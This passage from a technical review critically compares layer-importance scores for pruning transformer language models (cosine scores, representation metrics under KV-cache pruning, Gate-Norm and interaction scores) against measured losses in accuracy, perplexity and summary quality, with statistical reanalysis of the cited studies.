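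Pooling the datasets also limits how high the correlation can be. A layer's cosine score hardly changes from one dataset to another, while its accuracy drop often does, so at best the score can track each layer's average drop. If the drops on any two datasets correlated at 0.5, and all ten datasets had the same average drop and the same spread, a score that tracked the layers' average drops perfectly would have a pooled correlation of only 0.74. Under the same assumptions, Pythia's pooled correlation of 0.46 would correspond to a correlation of 0.62 with the average drops, and OLMo's 0.15 would correspond to 0.20. These higher figures would matter more to an engineer pruning a model for general use, but OLMo's is still poor.

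Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how Hinostroza and colleagues used text to compute the score and to measure accuracy. For the score on C4 and the three instruction datasets, they joined texts into sequences that filled the model's context (4,096 tokens for Mistral) and averaged over every token of 256 such sequences. For accuracy, they presented the same texts one at a time and checked only the prediction of each text's last token. On the multiple-choice tests, the prompts for the score listed the options by letter, while the accuracy test appended the wording of each option to the question and took the most probable option as the answer. If a layer matters mostly at the tokens that determine the answer, removing it would affect accuracy a lot, but those tokens would have very little effect on its average score. Computing the score only at those tokens would show how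 much this matters, but Hinostroza and colleagues did not try it.

Leaving out the layers at both ends probably lowers the correlations too, since those layers are the most clearly relevant. The correlations therefore measure how well the score ranks the middle layers, not how well it identifies the layers that are most obviously harmful to remove.

The correlations also don't show where the score fails. Pythia has the best correlation of the three models, yet the cosine score rates its layers 17 to 31 as nearly irrelevant on the four datasets that Hinostroza and colleagues followed through training. Removing some of those layers hurts performance considerably. The score also can't identify harmful layers, because its lowest value is zero, which means only that a layer doesn't change the vector's direction. Mistral's layer 23 was harmful on MathInstruct, where removing it improved the model's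 results.

Cosine scores also changed more steadily during training than accuracy drops did. In OLMo and Pythia, the scores of most layers stayed level or rose gradually from one checkpoint to the next, while the accuracy lost by removing each layer rose and fell in no clear pattern. Hinostroza and colleagues suggest that layers may take on temporary roles. These fluctuations could also be partly noise, which would explain some of the poor correlation between the two measures.

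### How wrong the rankings are

Hinostroza and colleagues' rank table covers three models, ten datasets and 28 layers, which gives 840 pairs of ranks. The score's error rate of 93.8 per cent means that about 52 of these pairs match exactly. A random ordering, with an error rate of 96.4 per cent, would match about 30.

Even an excellent importance score could get every layer's rank wrong. Suppose a score ranks 28 layers in their true order, except that it swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Every rank is wrong, but Spearman's rho is 0.992 and the errors are too small to matter in practice.

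Hinostroza and colleagues recognise that near misses matter less, and report that 53.6 per cent of the rankings were substantially wrong. They count a ranking as substantially wrong if it falls in a red cell of their chart of true rank against rank by score. Green cells are exact matches, blue cells are "low-cost misrankings" and red cells are all the others. They don't state how far off a rank must be for its cell to be red.

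Without the cut-off, it is impossible to judge the figure. The share of substantial errors that a random ordering would make depends heavily on it:

| Largest error that still counts as minor | Substantial errors in a random ordering |
|---|---|
| 3 places | 76.5% |
| 5 places | 64.5% |
| 7 places | 53.6% |

The cosine score would be much better than chance if the blue cells covered errors of up to three places, but it would do exactly as well as shuffling the layers if they covered errors of up to seven. The correlations make the seven-place reading unlikely, at least for Pythia, and they are much better evidence about the score than either percentage.

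### A small change with a large effect

The cosine score fails worst on layer 16 of OLMo. The layer scores very low, so a pruning method based on the score would remove it early. But removing it lowers accuracy by an average of 66 per cent over the ten datasets, and reduces the model to guessing on ARC-Challenge. The 66 per cent must be a relative loss, not percentage points, because even a perfect model is only 50 points above chance on a two-option test such as BoolQ. Layer 8 is also critical to OLMo. Each of these layers contributes ten data points to the pooled correlation, one per dataset, so layer 16 alone may account for much of OLMo's poor result.

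Hinostroza and colleagues prove that such failures can be total, however low the layer's cosine score. For any positive number ε and any set of distinct inputs with correct labels, there is a transformer with at least three layers that labels every input correctly but gets every answer wrong when a particular middle layer is removed. That layer has a cosine score of exactly ε, lower than any other layer's.

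Their construction relies on two conditions. First, a later layer must amplify the small change that the low-scoring layer makes, which they call a snowball effect. Second, the vector must contain dimensions that don't affect the answer, so that other layers can get high scores by making large changes there.

An example with a two-number vector shows both conditions. Suppose a model ignores the second number and answers "yes" if the first number's final value is above 50, and "no" otherwise. The correct answer is "yes", and the starting vector is (0, 1).

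| Layer | What the layer adds | Vector afterwards | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101 to the second number | (0, −100) | 2 |
| 2 | 1 to the first number | (1, −100) | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 100 times the first number to the first, and 101 to the second | (101, 1) | 0.9999 |

The full model outputs "yes". Without layer 2, layer 3 receives (0, −100) and has nothing to amplify, so the vector ends at (0, 1) and the output is "no". Without layer 1, the vector ends at (101, 102) and the output is still "yes". The output therefore depends on layer 2, which has a score of almost zero, and not on layer 1, which has the highest possible score.

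Both conditions are necessary here. If layer 3 did not amplify the first number, that number would end at 1 and the model would output "no" with or without layer 2. If layer 1 did not make the second number so large, layer 2 would change (0, 1) to (1, 1), a 45-degree turn with a score of 0.29.

The proof uses the same mechanism with more dimensions. For a task with several classes, the starting vector stores the right class in coordinates that the final classifier ignores. The second layer writes a small copy of this signal into coordinates that the classifier uses, and the third layer amplifies the copy while adding a weak signal for a wrong class. Without the second layer, only the signal for the wrong class remains. The result also holds with normalisation, because every token vector has the same mean and variance, so suitable parameters can undo the rescaling exactly.

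Hinostroza and colleagues point out that an irrelevant change spread over many moderate numbers has the same effect as one enormous number. If all 4,096 numbers in a vector equal 1, raising one of them to 2 gives a cosine score of about 0.0001. Vectors of this size are normal in language models, so a layer can easily make a precise and important change that barely affects the score.

The two-number example also shows that a measure of a layer's importance has to take account of the later layers. Suppose layer 3 instead added 100 to the first number regardless of its input. The model would then answer "yes" with or without layer 2, but layer 2's input and output would be the same as before. Any score computed only from those two vectors, whatever the formula, must therefore give layer 2 the same value in both models, although layer 2 is essential only in the original.

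The theorem shows that a transformer with this weakness exists. Hinostroza and colleagues set its weights by hand, and the proof doesn't show how often training produces anything similar. The cosine score could still be right nearly all the time. In Lad and colleagues' deletion experiments, described earlier, GPT-2 and Pythia models usually kept most of their accuracy after losing a single layer. They could not have done so if nearly every small change were greatly amplified, which suggests that extreme amplification isn't typical.

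Hinostroza and colleagues believe that both conditions arise naturally, especially when a model does one narrow task and much of its processing is irrelevant to the answer. They cite layer 16 of OLMo as an observed snowball effect, but they observed only a low score together with a large drop in accuracy. They did not follow the layer's small change through the later layers to see whether it grew. The same result could occur without amplification if layer 16 wrote directly in a direction to which the model's final conversion into logits is very sensitive. Either explanation counts against the cosine score, but they imply different things about how OLMo works.

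### Predicting perplexity

Gahtan and colleagues found the cosine score much more useful, though they compared it with a weak alternative. Their main subject is effective depth, a measure of similarity among all of a model's layers. To see whether it could also guide pruning, they calculated how much removing each layer changes a model's effective depth. They then skipped layers in the order given by this change or by the cosine score, and recorded perplexity on held-out web text.

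| Layers skipped | Llama-3.1-8B, by cosine score | Llama-3.1-8B, by effective depth | OLMo-2-1B, by cosine score | OLMo-2-1B, by effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 662 | 17.9 | 1,322 |
| 6 | 18.5 | 89,183 | 2,021 | 190,276 |
| 8 | 56.1 | 487,295 | 16,091 | 2,768,762 |

The difference is very large, mostly because effective depth performed so badly. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing eight layers chosen by effective depth raised Llama's perplexity above that, so the method had evidently selected layers the model needs. Gahtan and colleagues don't recommend effective depth for pruning. They included the test to show that it describes whole models, while the cosine score describes individual layers.

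Comparing the cosine score with a random choice of layers, or with a choice based on measured perplexity, would have been more informative. The experiment shows that choosing layers by cosine score avoids disastrous removals in these two models, at least for the first few layers removed from Llama. This is compatible with the weak correlations that Hinostroza and colleagues found, because they had excluded the layers whose removal was most likely to be disastrous.

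Even when Gahtan and colleagues used the cosine score to choose which layers to skip, they could skip very few. In eight models, they counted how many layers they could skip before perplexity rose by more than 10 per cent, which corresponds to an increase in loss of about 0.095. OLMo-2-1B and Pythia-1.4B could not lose even the layer with the lowest score. Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3.5-9B could lose one, and two other Qwen models could lose two. The test went from two skipped layers to four, so a model that could have lost three would count as two. It also can't distinguish a bad choice of layer from a model in which no layer is dispensable.

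Hu, Xu and Zhan (2026), in *Logits-Based Block Pruning with Affine Transformations for Large Language Models*, plot several importance scores for each layer beside the perplexity after removing it. They conclude that existing scores may not reflect a layer's true importance, but they give no correlations. The one mismatch they describe is for SLEB, not the cosine score. SLEB measures how much the prediction loss changes when a layer is removed, and it rated layers 9 and 25 as fairly important, although removing them hardly affected perplexity. This is strange because loss and perplexity should rank layers identically on the same text. The discrepancy presumably comes from differences in the text samples or in how the methods calculate the loss.

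Their own score compares the model's largest logits before and after removing a layer. Like measured perplexity, it requires a separate ablation for each layer, so it doesn't save compute as the cosine score does.

The lists of removed layers in Hu and colleagues' appendix allow a more useful comparison. They include the first nine layers removed by ShortGPT, which uses the cosine score, and the first nine removed by Shortened LLaMA, which in Hu and colleagues' version removes each layer separately and ranks the layers by the resulting perplexity. The number of layers on both lists is therefore the top-k overlap (k = 9) between the cosine score and measured performance loss.

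| Model | Layers in the model | Layers on both lists of nine | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 6 | 1.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32 | 3 | 2.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 40 | 8 | 2.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 80 | 2 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | 3 | 2.9 |

The table omits a ninth model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, because its perplexity-based list repeats that of Qwen2.5-7B number for number, which looks like a copying error.

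The overlap is well above chance in all four Qwen models and in LLaMA-2-13B, and close to chance in the other three. The chance figures are a little too low because they assume that any layer can be chosen, while any sensible method avoids the layers at the ends. In a 28-layer model, excluding the first two and last two layers raises the expected overlap from 2.9 to 3.4.

Where the lists disagree, the layers selected for removal by cosine score are consistently deeper than those selected by perplexity. In LLaMA-2-7B, all nine layers selected by cosine score lie between layers 17 and 27, while six of the nine selected by perplexity are layer 15 or earlier. In LLaMA-2-70B, the cosine score gives layers 53 to 65, while perplexity gives seven layers from the first half of the model. This pattern would be expected if the growing residual stream lowers the scores of later layers without making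 them less useful.

Choosing layers by perplexity does not always preserve accuracy better, however. Hu and colleagues also used each method to remove about a tenth of the layers from each model, then tested accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing the layers chosen by cosine score gave a worse perplexity on C4 than removing those chosen by perplexity (10.31 against 9.36), but a better average accuracy (64.2 per cent against 61.6). LLaMA-3.2-3B showed the same pattern, with an accuracy of 57.7 per cent for the cosine score against 54.6. In LLaMA-2-70B, the cosine score was worse on both measures, with an accuracy of 70.1 per cent against 73.6. These tests removed several layers together, so they do not measure the drop from removing a single layer. They do show that a score can disagree with measured perplexity and still identify layers that matter less for accuracy.

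## Representation metrics at four stages of a layer compared with lost summary quality

Dehghanighobadi and Fischer tested six metrics that describe the vectors at a single point in a layer. They calculated each metric at the four stages of every layer in Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then impaired one layer at a time and measured how much worse the models summarised long documents. Some correlations between the metrics and the lost summary quality are stronger than any Hinostroza and colleagues found for the cosine score, but few hold across models and datasets.

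### Pruning one layer's cache

The intervention leaves the layer in place but removes some of the earlier tokens its attention can use. An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. For a new token, the head compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the tokens' values. The model stores old keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. As *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) explains, the cache grows in proportion to the text's length, so engineers often limit its size by scoring the tokens and keeping only the highest-scoring ones.

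When the cache loses a token, its weight is shared out among the tokens that remain. If the token had weight a and value v, and the head's output was o, the output changes by

a (o − v) / (1 − a)

This follows from the deletion formula in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026). Deleting a token with an attention weight of 0.2 moves the output o by a quarter of the distance between o and the token's value v. If v equals o, deleting the token doesn't change the output, however much attention the token received.

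*Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) sums such changes over all heads to get the change in the residual stream. The sum is exact only for the pruned layer, with its queries, keys and values held fixed. The altered stream then changes what later layers compute, so the drop in summary quality is a total effect that includes those later changes.

Pruning is much milder than deleting a layer. The MLP keeps running, attention still works on the remaining tokens, and every other layer keeps its own copy of the discarded tokens. Pruning an indispensable layer could cause almost no drop in summary quality if the layer's attention relies on a few tokens that the pruning method always keeps. The experiment therefore measures only how much a layer depends on its less-attended tokens, rather than the layer's overall importance to the model.

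*Random Attention* (2026) planted a fact in a text and controlled which heads kept it in their caches. The model almost never retrieved the fact when only one head had kept it, but could when several had. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer combine the attention scores of all heads before choosing which tokens to keep, so a discarded token presumably disappears from the whole layer and survives only in other layers.

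The drop also depends on how the method chooses tokens. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer keep those that have received the most attention. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) found that in Mistral-7B, the tokens with the largest attention weights are often not those with the largest projected values, and that the sizes of these values vary more in deeper layers. Choosing by attention alone might therefore discard useful tokens more often in deep layers and make those layers look more sensitive than they are. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer tried two token scores that include the size of the values, but these barely changed Gemma's results when every layer was pruned equally. That makes a large distortion less likely, though it doesn't rule one out for individual layers.

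The models read each document in chunks of 1,024 tokens and pruned the cache after each chunk. A pruned layer therefore had less context both for reading the rest of the document and for writing the summary. The documents were scientific papers (arXiv), biomedical articles (PubMed), government reports (GovReport) and court judgments (LegalCase), each between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens long. The measure of summary quality was ROUGE-1, which is based on how many single words a summary shares with a reference summary.

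### Six metrics with borrowed names

Most of the metrics come from Skean and colleagues' work on text embeddings, but Dehghanighobadi and Fischer calculate several differently. In the table, o is the average of a document's token vectors at one stage of one layer, and a is the same average after deleting each word with probability 0.1.

| Metric | Dehghanighobadi and Fischer | Skean and colleagues |
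|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy | −Σ p log p, where each p is one singular value's share of their sum | The same formula with squared singular values |
| Effective rank | The exponential of spectral entropy | A separate quantity, related to entropy by an inequality |
| Curvature | One minus the average cosine similarity between a token and its five nearest neighbours | The average angle between one token-to-token step and the next |
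| DiME | 1 − cos(o, a) | The entropy of true pairs of altered texts compared with that of random pairs |
| LiDAR | The distance between o and a | The spread of altered copies within a text compared with the spread between texts |
| InfoNCE | A loss for matching each document to its altered copy | The same kind of loss, with two altered copies |

Singular values measure how far the token vectors spread in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of each singular value's share of their sum. If the vectors spread equally over 100 directions, the effective rank is 100. If there are two singular values, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is 1.75. Skean and colleagues' entropy uses squared singular values, which gives the largest directions more influence. The shares are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the exponential of the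 entropy is 1.38. This contradicts a theorem in their paper, which states that the effective rank is never above the exponential of their entropy. Their proof assumes that the singular values and their squares can both add up to 1, which is impossible when more than one singular value is above zero.

Dehghanighobadi and Fischer also subtract the average token vector first, which removes any direction that all the tokens share. These choices may explain why the two studies disagree about the stages. Skean and colleagues found that entropy fell markedly after a sublayer's output was added to the residual stream, while the outputs were only mildly compressed. In Dehghanighobadi and Fischer's data, the attention output has the lowest average effective rank of the four stages in every model and dataset. For Gemma on arXiv papers, the average is 1,333 for the attention output and 1,718 after that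 output is added to the residual stream. The calculation may not be the only reason for the disagreement, because the models also differ and Skean and colleagues were describing the middle layers.

The two versions of curvature measure different things. If twelve tokens alternate between two vectors, each step reverses the one before, so Skean and colleagues' curvature is 180 degrees, the maximum. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer's curvature is zero because every token has five exact duplicates. Their version does not depend on word order and measures how isolated a token is from the most similar tokens in the document.

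The original DiME measures how much better the true pairs fit than random ones, so a high value means that the pairs match distinctively. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), a study of robot-control models, computes it by shuffling the pairs five times and subtracting the entropy of the true pairing from the average entropy of the shuffled ones. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer's DiME uses no random pairs. Its value is high when deleting words greatly changes the direction of the document's average vector, which is closer to the opposite of a good match.

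Their LiDAR depends on vector length. Before attention, the average DiME on arXiv papers is about 0.01 in both Gemma and Qwen, but the average LiDAR is 1.4 in Gemma and 8.1 in Qwen. The vectors turn by similar amounts in both models, so the difference comes mostly from Qwen's longer vectors. Residual stream vectors also get longer with depth, so LiDAR may partly measure a layer's position. The original *LiDAR* (2023) was an effective rank designed to predict which of several pretrained models would do best with a simple classifier on top.

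InfoNCE is the only one of the three perturbation metrics that still compares documents with each other. For document i, its usual form is

−log [exp(sim(oᵢ, aᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(oᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)]

where sim is a measure of similarity, τ is a constant and the sum runs over all the documents in the batch. The loss is low if a document is much closer to its own altered copy than to the copies of other documents. A layer can have a low DiME and a high InfoNCE at once, if all documents produce nearly the same average vector. Qwen shows this pattern on arXiv papers: after attention is added to the stream, DiME is at its lowest (0.007) and InfoNCE at its highest (3.61). The vectors are stable there, but they hardly distinguish one paper from another.

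Skean and colleagues found strong correlations between their metrics and how well each layer's vectors worked as text embeddings, with DiME strongest in Pythia-410M. That result is not evidence that these six metrics predict damage from pruning, because embedding performance is a different outcome and they calculated DiME differently.

### How much the layers differ

Before comparing the metrics with the drops in summary quality, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer checked that the choice of pruned layer matters. They calculated the variance of average performance across layers, then shuffled the layer labels 10,000 times and recalculated it each time. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the real variance exceeded every shuffled one. The p-value was therefore 1/10,001 in each case, the lowest that 10,000 shuffles can give.

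The test rejects the hypothesis that all layers are equally sensitive, but a single sensitive layer would be enough for that. With many documents, even small differences between layers would be statistically significant. The effect sizes are more useful. They measure how far the real variance is from the average shuffled variance, in standard deviations of the shuffled variances, and range from 10.86 for Qwen on LegalCase to 163.38 for Gemma on GovReport.

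These figures also give a rough idea of how reliable the drops are. If the shuffled averages are like independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard deviation of their variance across 27 layers is about 28 per cent of its mean. On that assumption, the real variance was about 46 times the shuffled average for Gemma on GovReport, but only about four times for Qwen on LegalCase. For Qwen, up to a quarter of the variance between layers could therefore be noise, and even a score that tracked the true drops perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.87 with the measured ones. Noise of this size can't explain the many correlations near zero.

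### Correlations by stage

Dehghanighobadi and Fischer computed Spearman's rho between each metric and the loss in summary quality, over 27 layers in Gemma and Qwen and 31 in Llama. A positive value means pruning tended to do more damage in layers where the metric was higher. The selection below shows how much the correlations vary.

| Metric | Model and dataset | Before attention | After attention | After the addition | After the MLP |
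|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Gemma, LegalCase | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Curvature | Llama, LegalCase | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Curvature | Qwen, arXiv | −0.27 | −0.51 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| DiME | Gemma, GovReport | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| DiME | Llama, GovReport | 0.00 | −0.23 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Effective rank | Llama, LegalCase | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Effective rank | Llama, GovReport | −0.36 | −0.17 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
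| InfoNCE | Llama, PubMed | −0.06 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.41 |
| InfoNCE | Llama, GovReport | 0.32 | −0.09 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| InfoNCE | Qwen, LegalCase | −0.29 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Curvature in Gemma on LegalCase gives the highest values here, but the relationship is reversed at all four stages in Qwen on arXiv papers. A plausible explanation for the Gemma result is that the tokens left in the cache can stand in for discarded tokens that were close neighbours, but not for isolated ones. However, the same argument should apply to Qwen.

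In Llama, layers with high effective rank are more sensitive to pruning on court judgments but less sensitive on government reports. Both results are significant when effective rank is measured before attention. An engineer who used results from one of these datasets to choose which layers to prune would choose the wrong ones for the other.

DiME's correlation with the drop in summary quality depends on the model. In Gemma, it is significant and positive in 15 of 16 cases (four datasets at four stages). In Llama, it is significant in none of the 16. In Qwen, it is significant in two, both after the MLP, with a rho of 0.49 on arXiv and −0.39 on LegalCase. Llama's results count against the plausible explanation that, in transformers generally, layers that react strongly to missing words also do worse when cached tokens are missing. Gemma's correlations could also come from something else that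 varies with depth, since the four datasets share the same 27 layers and are not independent confirmations.

The choice of stage can matter as much as the choice of metric. In Qwen on arXiv papers, effective rank has a rho of 0.46 before attention, −0.19 after attention and 0.45 after the addition. The first and third values describe the residual stream before and after one addition, so their similarity isn't surprising. The second describes the attention output, which is a different set of vectors, and its effective rank evidently carries different information. The two residual stream values can also differ, as with InfoNCE in Llama on PubMed, where rho is −0.06 before attention and −0.37 after the addition.

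### The case for InfoNCE after attention

The counts of correlations with p below 0.05 don't support Dehghanighobadi and Fischer's claim that InfoNCE measured after attention is the most consistent predictor. The next table gives these counts for three metrics in eleven combinations of model and dataset. It omits only Gemma on arXiv, which could add at most one to each count.

| Metric | Before attention | After attention | After the addition | After the MLP |
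|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| DiME | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Curvature | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

InfoNCE's correlation with lost summary quality was significant less often after attention than at any other stage. It was significant there only for Gemma on LegalCase and Llama on PubMed and arXiv. The two Llama values are identical to four decimal places (−0.5053), which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Averaged across the eleven combinations, the correlation was also weaker after attention (−0.25) than before attention (−0.27) or after the addition (−0.30), though slightly stronger than after the MLP (−0.24).

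The evidence for InfoNCE is stronger in general than at any particular stage. All 17 of its significant correlations are negative, and they occur in all three models, so pruning tends to do more damage in layers where documents are easier to tell apart. The other metrics are less consistent: two of curvature's 14 significant correlations have the opposite sign from the rest, as does one of DiME's 14. However, InfoNCE's average correlation of about −0.3 is weak, and on GovReport it didn't correlate significantly with the drops in Gemma or Llama at any stage.

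Chance alone is unlikely to explain so many significant results. Of the 132 tests in the table, 45 were significant, compared with the 6 or 7 expected if no metric were related to the drop. However, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer report no correction for multiple tests. Only three of the 132 correlations would survive a Bonferroni correction for all 288 in the full set, and all three involve curvature in Gemma on LegalCase. The 288 also include duplicates, since effective rank and spectral entropy have identical correlations at all four stages in Gemma on GovReport.

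### Summary length

The drop in ROUGE-1 partly measures how much the model wrote. The correlation across layers between ROUGE-1 and output length ranged from 0.52 to 0.99, depending on the model and dataset. At the upper end, ranking layers by lost summary quality is nearly the same as ranking them by how much pruning shortened the summaries.

ROUGE-1 penalises short outputs heavily. Suppose a reference summary has 200 words and the model writes only 20, all of which occur in the reference. Precision is 100 per cent, but recall is only 10 per cent, so the F1 score is 18 per cent.

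In Dehghanighobadi and Fischer's examples, pruning the most sensitive layer reduced Gemma's summary of a paper on charge transport in carbon chains to a sentence fragment and a list of keywords. Llama's summary of a judgment about a bank's share allotments became one sentence that stated the question before the court but not the answer. Both models produced real summaries when a less sensitive layer was pruned instead. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer call the sensitive layers "content amplification layers" and consider them critical for preserving information.

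The summaries did get worse, but the model might have either lost the information or kept it and stopped writing too soon. Pruning could make the model stop early by, for example, discarding the instruction to summarise, which comes at the start of the prompt. Requiring the pruned models to write summaries of equal length would help separate the two explanations. Without that test, a metric that correlates with the drop in summary quality may be identifying the layers that keep the model writing rather than those that hold a document's content.

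### Dividing the cache between layers

Dehghanighobadi and Fischer also tested whether InfoNCE is useful in practice. They discarded 60 per cent of the whole cache, either equally from every layer or in proportions based on each layer's InfoNCE. No layer could lose more than 70 per cent, so the method works mainly by letting some layers keep much more than average. They also tried protecting the middle layers, which requires no metric, and a mixture of the two approaches. The table gives Gemma's results, including a second measure that uses sentence embeddings to compare the summaries' meaning.

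| How the cache was divided | arXiv, ROUGE-1 | arXiv, similarity | GovReport, ROUGE-1 | GovReport, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 39.09 | 79.42 | 37.61 | 87.25 |
| Equally | 26.75 | 55.09 | 26.76 | 62.05 |
| By InfoNCE | 29.75 | 61.98 | 28.43 | 70.24 |
| Middle layers protected | 28.47 | 57.96 | 23.24 | 61.82 |
| Two middle layers protected, the rest by InfoNCE | 29.54 | 61.19 | 24.13 | 65.90 |

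On arXiv papers, dividing the cache among layers according to InfoNCE recovered 3 of the 12.3 ROUGE-1 points lost when all layers were pruned equally, or about a quarter. On GovReport, it recovered 15 per cent of the lost ROUGE-1 and a third of the lost similarity. Protecting the middle layers gave more than half of the same ROUGE-1 gain on arXiv papers but made summaries worse on GovReport.

The correlations describe damage to one layer at a time, while a real system prunes nearly all the layers together, and InfoNCE was still useful under those conditions. It even helped Gemma on GovReport, where none of its correlations with the single-layer drops was significant. A modest correlation may be enough when the method only shifts the budget between layers and never removes one. Alternatively, the gain may have little to do with the ranking. For instance, the method leaves one layer unpruned,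 which could account for part of the improvement if equal pruning did not spare that layer too.

The results on question answering suggest that the metric isn't always responsible for the gain. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents, Llama's accuracy was 72 per cent with the full cache and 47 per cent with equal pruning. Dividing the cache among layers according to InfoNCE raised it to 67 per cent, and protecting the middle layers raised it to 66 per cent. In Gemma, protecting the middle layers gave 23 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for InfoNCE.

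The largest gain is hard to interpret. On Qasper, a set of yes-or-no questions about scientific papers, Gemma's accuracy rose from 6 per cent with equal pruning to 38 per cent with InfoNCE. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, as did Gemma with its full cache. With equal pruning, Gemma probably answered most of the questions with something other than "yes" or "no", so the gain may show only that it followed the required format more often with InfoNCE.

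Researchers could test whether InfoNCE's ranking matters by randomly shuffling its budgets among the layers and checking whether performance falls. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer used only InfoNCE to set budgets, but curvature or DiME would be a natural alternative for Gemma, since both correlate better with Gemma's drops on GovReport. Budgets based on the measured drops would show how much a better score could improve performance.

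They also compared their method only with pruning all layers equally, although other methods already divide the cache unevenly. *DynamicKV* (2024) adjusts each layer's share while the model reads the prompt, because the number of tokens worth keeping in a layer varies with the task. *Lethe*, by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, adapts the pruning to the layer and to how far the model has got in generating its answer. Unlike a fixed score for each layer, methods like these can respond to the differences between datasets that reversed several of the correlations.

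## Weight-based and gradient-based scores compared with disabling sublayers

The cosine score and the representation metrics both require running text through the model. Some other scores need only the model's weights, and a gradient can estimate the results of many ablations without performing them. Scores from several of these methods correlate at more than 0.8 with measured effects, a much stronger correlation than the cosine score has with accuracy. However, many of the highest correlations come from experiments in which the score and the measurement have a lot in common.

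### Gate-Norm

If zᵢ and zⱼ are the normalised vectors of two tokens, an attention head's comparison of the first token's query with the second token's key gives, before the softmax,

zᵢᵀ W_q W_kᵀ zⱼ / √d

where W_q and W_k are learned weight matrices and d is the length of the query. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *GatePrune*, multiply the two matrices and define the attention sublayer's Gate-Norm as the Frobenius norm of the product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Scoring and pruning a 13-billion-parameter model this way takes about 300 milliseconds on a graphics card.

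If the product is small, every comparison gives a number near zero, and the softmax gives all the earlier tokens nearly equal weight. The head then averages the tokens' values instead of selecting among them. Saikumar and Varghese split the sublayer's output into this plain average, u, and a part that depends on which tokens the head selects. The selective part shrinks with the Gate-Norm, m, so the sublayer's cosine score is at most about

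(|u|² + C m²) / |x|²

where x is the vector entering the sublayer and C is a constant. The Gate-Norm places no limit on u. If W_q contained only zeros, the Gate-Norm would be zero, but the sublayer could still add a large average to the residual stream. Saikumar and Varghese acknowledge this and rely on their observation that the whole attention output is small in late layers.

The bound also does not hold for LLaMA models, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position before comparing them. This puts a rotation matrix between W_q and W_kᵀ, and the resulting product can be large even when W_q W_kᵀ is zero. Gate-Norm therefore has only empirical support for these models.

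To test Gate-Norm, Saikumar and Varghese removed each of the 40 attention sublayers of LLaMA-13B v1, a 2023 model, one at a time. The Spearman correlation between Gate-Norm and the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text was 0.85. Gate-Norm also had a correlation of 0.91 with both the cosine score and the size of the attention output relative to its input.

With 40 independent sublayers, the 95 per cent interval for the first correlation would be 0.71 to 0.93. If the correlation between neighbouring sublayers were 0.8 for both Gate-Norm and perplexity, the effective sample size would be only about 9, and the interval would widen to 0.30 to 0.98. Even then, there would probably be some relationship.

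The experiment doesn't show that Gate-Norm is better than the cosine score. Saikumar and Varghese don't report the correlation between the cosine score and the rise in perplexity, but both rank the sublayers much as Gate-Norm does, so the correlation must be between 0.56 and 0.99. The cosine score must therefore work reasonably well in this setting too, and it could work better than Gate-Norm.

Depth probably explains part of the result. In LLaMA-13B v2, the 16 attention sublayers with the lowest Gate-Norm are in layers 23 to 36, 38 and 39, and 14 are among the last 16 layers. Removing sublayers by Gate-Norm gave lower perplexity than removing the same number from the end of the model, so the score contains some information beyond depth. However, much of the advantage could come from keeping layer 40, the last one.

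The main limitation is that the correlation comes from one older model and one outcome. Saikumar and Varghese also tested other models, and in Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, Gate-Norm did worse than random selection. Removing only the attention sublayer with the lowest Gate-Norm gave a perplexity of 7.23, while removing one at random gave 6.82 on average. The cosine score also gave 7.23. In Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing the sublayer with the lowest Gate-Norm was slightly less harmful than removing one at random. A high correlation across a whole model evidently doesn't guarantee that the lowest-ranked sublayer is safe to remove. Saikumar and Varghese also did not measure accuracy after single removals, and Gate-Norm can't score MLPs, which have no queries or keys.

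### Interaction scores

Chen and colleagues use both weights and activations to score how strongly a component influences later ones. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can split the input of any later sublayer into the parts from each earlier component.

For a later MLP, the interaction score is the length of c W_up, where c is the earlier component's output and W_up is the MLP's first weight matrix. This measures how much the component contributes to the inputs of the MLP's neurons. For a later attention head, the score measures how much the component's contribution to the query–key comparisons varies across the tokens the head can attend to, as a standard deviation. A contribution that is the same for every token scores zero because it doesn't change the softmax's output. Chen and colleagues add up the scores over all later heads or all later MLPs, using 1,000 sentences.

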